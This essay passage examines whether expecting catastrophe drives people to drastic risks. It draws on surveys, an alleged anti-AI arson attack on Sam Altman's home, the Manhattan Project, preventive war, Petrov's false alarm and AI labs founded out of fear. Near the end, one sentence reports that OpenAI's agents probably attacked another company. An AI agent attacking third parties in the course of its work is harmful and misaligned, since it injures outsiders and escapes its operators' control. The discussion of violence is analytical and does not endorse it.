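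*Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (de Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) analysed monthly surveys of 472 British and French adults. Each month, participants made seven imaginary choices between a 50% chance of €800 and a guaranteed sum, which ranged from €100 to €700. They also rated their risk of becoming destitute, losing a suitable home and losing suitable work. The study is unusually relevant here because it measured how strongly people expected a personal disaster, as well as how poor they were.

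| Group of answers | Accepted more than four of the seven gambles | Refused every gamble |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 6% | 17.4% |
| The 5% with the least income relative to basic costs | 8.4% | 34.7% |
| The 5% with the greatest expectation of personal ruin | 12% | 23.7% |

People who expected ruin were twice as likely as the whole sample to take gambles that were bad on average, such as giving up a certain €500 for a 50% chance of €800. They were also more likely to refuse every gamble, including those that were good on average. De Courson and colleagues had predicted both patterns, because people should avoid risks when they are just above the desperation threshold and take them when they are just below it.

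The evidence for a single turning point was less consistent. A turning point appeared when the researchers used people's own expectations and fitted two straight lines to the data, but their other analyses did not clearly confirm it. Panic might also make people report both more fear of ruin and more willingness to gamble, without one causing the other. Still, the study gives a good reason to look beyond averages. People who found it harder to manage financially took fewer risks on average, and that average alone would have hidden the minority who took more.

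### What pessimistic climate experts support

Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs about climate change impacts*, analysed a survey of 723 negotiators and scientists involved in international climate policy. The respondents came from 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019).

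Experts who expected severe global climate damage and had little confidence in current efforts to cut emissions were more opposed to geoengineering than their less pessimistic colleagues. Dannenberg had expected the opposite, as she explains in *The future of geoengineering* (Springer Nature Research Communities). She and Zitzelsberger found the pattern they had expected only for damage to the experts' own countries. Those who expected severe damage at home were more open to geoengineering.

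Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, also found the first result surprising. Experts who think the climate is fragile may also expect an attempt to engineer it to go badly. Experts who have watched governments fail to cut emissions may doubt that the same governments could manage the planet's temperature. In either case, an expert's reason for pessimism would also be a reason to distrust the remedy, as it is in Yudkowsky's argument against desperate schemes. The survey found only a correlation, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

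The result for damage at home fits the desperation model better, since the expected loss would affect the expert more directly. It also fits ordinary self-interest. A negotiator whose country will suffer badly from warming may support cooling because her country stands to gain, even if others would suffer. Her country could then become the free driver that economists worry about, even though pessimism about the world as a whole goes with restraint.

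The survey is better evidence about catastrophic risks than a game played for money, because the respondents know the subject and may influence whether anyone uses the technology. But they gave opinions about a policy, and someone who is more open to geoengineering may still be unwilling to launch aircraft without permission. Support for deployment may also be rare. In *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering*, a survey of climate experts in India and the United States, 3% supported deploying solar geoengineering and 35% opposed it. Most wanted more research.

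### Belief in the end of the world

Members of the public often expect a larger catastrophe than climate experts do. In *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans from several religious groups and with no religion. Nearly a third thought the world would end in their lifetime.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five kinds of global risk, such as environmental or technological risk. They then asked how severe the risk was, how far the person would tolerate its harmful effects, and whether they would support extreme action against it. Examples of extreme action include spending 10% of the country's GDP (IFLScience, *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*) and martial law (PsyPost, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*).

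UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw the risks as greater and were more willing to support extreme action. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less willing to support preventive measures. Someone who believes God has fixed the date has little reason to support spending heavily to change it.

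In July 2026, three months after the attack on Sam Altman's home, Abrams (2026) wrote in *Tech Policy Press* that the perception of a looming apocalypse "can encourage a higher tolerance for risk", which in turn makes people more willing to support and commit extreme actions. The article, *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, does not name a study, but the claim probably comes from Billet and colleagues. Its wording closely matches their abstract, which lists risk tolerance and willingness to support extreme action among the attitudes that apocalyptic beliefs predict.

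If that is the source, the claim goes well beyond it. In the study, tolerating a risk means putting up with the harm it may do, so a tolerant person might accept the harm from climate change and do nothing. PsyPost reports high tolerance among people who thought the end of the world would be good, and greater support for extreme action among people who thought it was near, but not that tolerance led to support for extreme action. The extreme measures that PsyPost and IFLScience mention are also things governments do, and a person who would vote for emergency spending might never consider arson. Because the survey measured beliefs and attitudes at the same time, it cannot establish that one caused the other.

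*Many fear the worst for humanity*, a University of Wollongong account of an earlier survey, reported a high perception of risk alongside strong support for an activist response. It also warned that the answers probably expressed general uncertainty and fear, and might not be estimates of particular dangers. Someone who tells a pollster that the world will end in her lifetime may not have in mind a probability that she would act on.

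Expecting catastrophe can also make people give up. Billet says that dread of a climate apocalypse makes young people less motivated to tackle climate change and have children, but this is his comment on why the research matters, not one of the study's findings. Individual cases are easier to find, such as Feynman's despair about bridge-building and the discouraged researcher Ladish mentioned.

The measured evidence that expecting catastrophe leads to inaction comes from people who think humans can't control the outcome. Despair about the climate could have the same effect if people conclude that nothing they do will matter, whatever they think the cause is. Billet told DW that people can tolerate exposure to distressing global threats if they believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards. Whether people act may therefore depend as much on how likely they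 think acting is to prevent disaster as on how likely they think disaster is if they don't act. Someone who thinks disaster is unavoidable has no more reason to try to prevent it than someone who thinks there is no danger.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. OpenAI told staff that nobody was injured and the damage was minimal, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. About an hour later, police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters.

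The man, Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly travelled from Texas to kill Altman. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home* reports allegations that he hit the headquarters' glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police recovered kerosene, lighters and a document opposing AI.

Prosecutors' account of the document is the main public evidence of Moreno-Gama's motive. Henrys's *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home* reports that the document called for crimes against AI executives and investors, and that one section was headed "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". The writer said that anyone who urged others to kill had to lead by example. Abrams reports that before the attack, Moreno-Gama told the makers of a podcast that AI would probably lead to human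 extinction.

He had also posted on PauseAI's online forum. Shapira, a member of the group, recalled about 30 messages. He said some suggested that little could be done and that the writer might take matters into his own hands, and that other members clearly rejected the idea. This is one sympathetic member's recollection, but it describes a group discouraging someone who was thinking of acting alone. After the attack, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI development, condemned the violence, as Stop AI did.

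Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and arson under state law, and with offences involving explosives and an unregistered firearm under federal law. In June, police were investigating whether anyone had helped him. They were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026).

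He appeared in court on 8 July, and a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, where a court decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health had also emerged. No court had yet decided whether he was guilty.

If the allegations are true, the case shows that a person can expect human extinction, give it as a reason for violence and then act. It cannot show how often this happens or whether the belief caused the violence. A person already inclined to violence might adopt a belief that seems to justify it, and the belief might then affect the choice of target more than the decision to attack. One person's behaviour also cannot settle the separate dispute over whether the belief logically commits people to violence.

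Many people expect catastrophe without hurting anyone. If Billet and colleagues' figure held for all American adults, around 80 million would expect the world to end in their lifetime, though most may not be thinking of AI. To learn whether a belief makes violence more likely, researchers would have to compare people who hold it with similar people who don't. Suppose a million people think AI will probably kill everyone and one of them attacks an AI executive, while one of the other 200 million adults does the same for an unrelated reason. The believers would be 200 times as likely to attack, but 999,999 of them would have done nothing violent. With only one attacker in each group, that difference could easily be a coincidence.

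Such a small rate can still matter when one person can act alone. If each of a million people independently has a one in a million chance of attacking in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. As with the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the most extreme person in the group, so the average attitudes that surveys measure are a poor guide to whether anyone will act.

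## What happened when people acted on an expected catastrophe

Surveys and laboratory games suggest who might take a drastic risk, but they don't show what happens afterwards. A few well-known cases offer enough evidence to judge what people feared, how likely they thought it was, whether they were right, what they did and whether anyone could undo it.

### The German bomb

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard conceived of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt about it. Einstein was cautious, calling powerful new bombs "conceivable" but "much less certain" than a new source of energy (letter reproduced in Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His evidence about Germany was that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official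 was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium (Einstein, 1939). He did not say how likely a German bomb was.

By June 1942 the fear was much stronger, though the evidence was not. Arthur Compton, who directed the American project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that the Germans might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about German work. He correctly assumed that German physicists knew as much as American ones, but wrongly inferred that Germany would make the same choice. That month Germany decided against a full-scale effort. Its planners thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons.

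Evidence that the fear was mistaken came slowly. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Its agents could easily account for the movements of Werner Heisenberg, the leading German physicist, and saw no sign of the huge factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but said he could not accept this as final while definite possibilities remained.

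In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies, found German research documents in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called them "irrefutable" evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. At the time, eight months before the first American atomic test, he was less sure and wanted further confirmation.

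Under Groves's standard of proof, almost nothing could end the fear of a German bomb before Germany surrendered, because nobody could rule out a hidden project until then. By the break-even rule, evidence that a German bomb was unlikely should have weakened the case for an American one long before the surrender. If the chance of a German bomb falls from 50% to 1%, a deterrent against it is worth about a fiftieth as much, but inventing the weapon is just as dangerous.

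Joseph Rotblat did change his mind about working on the atomic bomb. Miller (2005) quotes his explanation that he wanted a bomb only so that the Allies could threaten to retaliate, and never meant anyone to use it, even against Germany. In March 1944 he heard General Groves say that the real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. He stayed on the Manhattan Project because he thought the Germans might find a shortcut to a bomb, as he recalls in *Joseph Rotblat*, and left at the end of the year, when he learned that they had given up trying to build one.

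Rotblat recalls in *Rotblat Account* why others stayed. Some wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by shortening the war with Japan, and a few agreed with him but feared for their careers. Most were content to let other people decide how to use their work. The security service produced a file accusing him of spying. Its chief admitted the file was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Colleagues who shared his original motive therefore could not weigh his reasons.

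Germany had no bomb for the Manhattan Project to deter. The project produced the weapons that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and Soviet spies stole information from it that helped their country test a bomb in 1949. In its peak year the project cost about 0.4% of American national income, which Congress would have been much less likely to spend on an unproven weapon in peacetime. Without the project, the bomb might have arrived as much as a decade later, after Stalin's death, though this is a guess.

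Rotblat could resign, but nobody could undo the knowledge of how to build a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have never lifted a finger". Rotblat was less certain, and forty years later he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation.

### Igniting the atmosphere

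The same scientists also considered whether their own bomb might destroy the world. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic explosion could fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, releasing enough heat to set off more fusion until the whole atmosphere burned. According to Wiescher and Langanke's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024), Robert Oppenheimer took a train across the country to discuss this with Compton, and they concluded that they needed more experiments.

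Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. He told Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepted this, and that he was completely certain by the first test in July 1945.

Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a secret report the following year. A fire in the atmosphere can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Hot electrons lose energy as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three scientists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that every fusion reaction released as much energy as the most energetic one possible, and still found that the losses were greater than the gains.

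The report was not entirely reassuring. The safety margin shrank at very high temperatures, and the report could not rule out some more complicated kind of burning. It also lacked measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory first made these measurements in the 1950s and found fusion to be less likely than the report had assumed.

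In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that it would have been better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Horgan, she wrote that he approved the test after calculating that the danger was slightly less than one in three million. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* gives the figure as three in a million, about nine times as high. Bethe said Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no danger at all.

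If Compton did have such a limit, he was far less willing to risk ending human life than the engineers were to risk causing a collapse. Suppose the project had a 5% chance of preventing a Nazi victory. Someone who would cancel it because of a three in a million chance of ending all human life must think human extinction more than 16,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory. But Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test, so by then the bomb could no longer prevent a Nazi victory.

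The physicists examined the danger of igniting the atmosphere more carefully than their fear of a German bomb. Several checked the calculation, and they made assumptions that favoured ignition, the outcome they hoped to rule out. Compton's warning about Germany also assumed the worst, but it supported the project he already wanted to accelerate. A pessimist could apply the same scrutiny to both kinds of danger, asking how her preferred act might cause a catastrophe and what evidence would show that the original threat had disappeared.

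### Preventive war

Political scientists call a war preventive if a state starts it because it expects to be weaker later and would rather fight now. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), Jack Levy distinguishes this from pre-emption, in which a state strikes because it thinks an attack is imminent. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains that an agreement may not prevent such a war, because the rising state cannot guarantee that it will keep a promise to be generous once it is stronger.

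Japan's leaders expected such a decline in 1941. Japan had been fighting in China for four years and bought about four fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that summer, the United States cut off the oil, and the Japanese navy expected its reserves to last about two years. In September the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, compared Japan to a sick patient who would gradually weaken without an operation. He said surgery would be extremely dangerous but offered some hope. Kokotajlo used a similar comparison in 2024 to defend acting when the world seems doomed.

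Nagano had already told the emperor that he was not sure Japan would win. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister the year before that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Such doubts hardly matter to someone who thinks ruin is certain. If the baseline probability of catastrophe is 100%, the chance of harm drops out of the break-even rule, and any chance of rescue seems to justify the act.

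But under the rule, every catastrophe counts as total, and Japan still had a great deal to lose. The war killed about three million Japanese and many millions of other people, left most of Japan's large cities in ruins, and ended in foreign occupation.

Decline was also certain only if Japan's leaders refused the main alternative to war, which was to withdraw from China and Indochina as the United States wanted. Withdrawal might have restored the supply of oil, but the army would not give up conquests for which so many of its soldiers had died. In predicting decline, the leaders took their own refusal for granted. By the end of the 1960s, Japan had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world without its empire, so it did not need the empire to prosper. However, it recovered with American protection and access to foreign markets, which its leaders could not have counted on in 1941.

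Leaders may also take a bad gamble because their interests differ from their country's. George Downs and David Rocke call this "gambling for resurrection" in a 1994 paper on leaders and war. Suppose a leader would lose her job if she made peace now, and her country would lose 10 units. If she fights on, there is a 20% chance of a victory in which the country loses nothing and an 80% chance of a defeat in which it loses 30. The country loses 24 units on average if she fights on, but her chance of keeping her job rises from zero to 20%. Emperor Hirohito later said that opposing the war would have led to a coup, which suggests that Japan's leaders had personal as well as national reasons to avoid retreat.

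A pessimist who expects to die in the catastrophe whatever she does is in a similar position, even if she doesn't want power.

Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had many nuclear weapons. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. The government disowned the speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, head of its Air War College, who had told a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

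The government also considered the idea in private. NSC-68, its secret strategy review of 1950, rejected a surprise attack, partly because the Soviet Union might not surrender and partly because many Americans would find the attack repugnant. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might one day require the United States to start a war at the most favourable moment. He never did, and the next year he publicly dismissed the idea.

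The war these Americans expected never came. This is evidence for restraint, but the United States may have been lucky. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even. Suppose a war in 1950 would have killed 10 million people and a later one 300 million. An early attack would have reduced expected deaths if it permanently removed the danger and the chance of a later war was otherwise more than about 3%.

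That last assumption is hard to defend. The Soviet army might have occupied Western Europe in response, and the Soviet Union could have rebuilt its weapons. The United States would have faced the same choice whenever another hostile country began to build a bomb. By holding back, the United States kept the option of attacking later if the threat increased, although an attack would have become more dangerous as the Soviet arsenal grew.

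### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The nuclear standoff that followed depended on both sides recognising false alarms. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, Stanislav Petrov, was commanding an early-warning bunker near Moscow when its computers reported that American missiles were on their way. Tensions were high because the United States was planning to deploy new missiles in Europe (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*) and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

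Petrov doubted the warning because he had learned to expect a massive American attack, but the computers showed only five missiles. The satellite system was also new, and ground radar had not detected anything. He was still unsure. "I was only 50/50," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). Investigators later found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

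Petrov refused to confirm an attack, but accounts differ about what else he did. The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says he broke his instructions by not reporting the launches to his superiors. Other evidence suggests that the computers passed the alarm up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov called his superiors to insist it was false.

Petrov was probably not the only person who could have prevented a nuclear war, although Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) credits him with averting one. At least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before launching. A confirmed warning might have led the leadership to raise the forces' readiness, which would still have been dangerous in 1983.

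His estimate of a 50% chance that the attack was real did not require him to raise the alarm. Confirming a real attack earlier would have saved few lives, because Soviet forces expected to be able to retaliate after the first explosions, but confirming a false alarm would have moved two frightened countries closer to war.

The case supports both restraint and independent judgment, because Petrov used his judgment to avoid escalation. His superiors could still have responded if radar had detected missiles a few minutes later, but nobody could have recalled missiles after a retaliatory launch.

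Petrov's case offers less support for acting without other people's agreement. Suppose each of four officers has a 90% chance of recognising a false alarm, and their judgments are independent. If any one of them can launch missiles alone, a false alarm has a 34% chance of causing a launch. If all four must agree, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000, but it rises to 1 in 10 if the other three simply believe the first. Several layers of command are safest when people in each layer are willing to disagree, as Petrov was.

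Petrov's superiors gave him little reason to hold back the warning. He told the BBC that if he had reported an attack, "nobody would have said a word against it". RFE/RL reports that his superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. Hockey coaches wait too long to take a sensible risk because they fear criticism, and an officer in Petrov's position could pass on a false warning for the same reason.

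In 1979 and 1980, a training tape and worn-out computer chips produced several false American warnings of Soviet attacks. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that such warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would stop them from getting out of control. The people who caught those mistakes are much less famous than Petrov, but together they are better evidence than he is that a system of checks can work.

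### Companies founded by people who feared AI

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. The two men and several others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December, and its founding announcement said the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

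In the *OpenAI Charter* (2018), OpenAI said it had to be at the forefront of AI because it believed campaigning for safety would not be enough to influence how AGI affected society. It also warned that a race late in AGI's development could leave too little time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that came close to building AGI first.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 for similar reasons. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said that researchers needed access to the most advanced models to study their dangers properly. In its 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the company calls its position a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

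This argument depends more on whether others would build the technology anyway, and whether the founders would be more careful, than on how likely catastrophe is. The probability does not have to be high, and Dario Amodei's own estimate is between 10% and 25%.

Critics say the companies hastened the race they feared. Google had developed capable chatbots but had been slow to release them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's management declared a "code red", according to the New York Times, and hurried out a competitor. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and its head, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that his company had made Google dance.

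Anthropic can point to its own restraint in reply. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic offered Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. This supports the prediction that someone else will go ahead if a careful company waits. But OpenAI's founders had made the same prediction, so it came true partly because people who believed it acted on it.

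The same reasoning has produced several competitors. OpenAI's founders didn't trust Google to lead, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Musk started another company, xAI, in 2023. As in the unilateralist's curse, the people most likely to found a company for this reason are those who most overestimate how careful they are compared with everyone else. Even if every founder is sincere, more companies can end up racing than any of them wanted.

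Another careful company can lower or raise the risk of catastrophe, depending on how likely it is to lead the field. Suppose the risk is 20% without the company, 15% if the company leads, and 23% if it only adds to the competition. Founding it then reduces the expected risk only if its chance of leading is above 37.5%. Three or more companies cannot all have a chance that high.

The companies have influenced one another somewhat. When Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as a careful leader would hope. But competition can also make companies less careful. Futures Garden's unsigned essay *The AI Race* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying after the company dropped its promise to pause that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had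 probably attacked another company, so intending to be careful had not been enough to prevent serious incidents.

By late 2026, founding such companies had not kept development in the hands of a single careful group. The record cannot establish whether powerful AI would otherwise have arrived later, or whether the companies' safety research and influence on governments will matter more than the time that may have been lost by speeding up AI development. It also cannot establish whether the founders' fear was justified, since the catastrophe they wanted to prevent has not happened but is still possible.

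Founding a company is also hard to undo. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, many for Microsoft, and he was back in charge within a week. Even if the board had closed OpenAI, its employees could have continued the same work elsewhere. They would have taken their knowledge with them, as physicists did when they left Los Alamos after the war.

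### Cases that people forget

The bomb, Pearl Harbor and Petrov's false alarm are famous because the stakes were high and the stories are dramatic, so we can't tell from them how often acting on an expected catastrophe does good or harm. Successes are especially easy to forget, because a prevented catastrophe looks much like one that was never going to happen. Suppose that out of 100 drastic acts, 20 prevent a catastrophe, 10 cause one and 70 make no difference. If people remember nine of the harmful acts but only four of the helpful ones, they are likely to conclude that such acts usually do harm.

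Examples of mistaken races have the same weakness. In the late 1950s, many American experts believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst, did not join his employer's generous pension plan because he did not expect to live long enough to collect it. A 1961 estimate found only four such Soviet missiles, compared with about 40 American ones. Belfield and Ruhl use cases like this as warnings, but they say in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that not every rush to build a weapon rests on a mistake. Governments sometimes underestimate rivals too. The United States had expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, and it took four years.

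Nobody can rerun these decisions to see what would have happened otherwise. A war in 1950 might have prevented a worse one or led to several more. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept its chatbots private for years, or another company might have released one within months.

Knowing the outcome also makes it hard to judge what people should have done with the evidence they had. Einstein regretted his letter because of a decision Germany made nearly three years after he signed it. If German planners had expected a bomb within 18 months and gone ahead, the same letter might now be a famous example of a timely warning.
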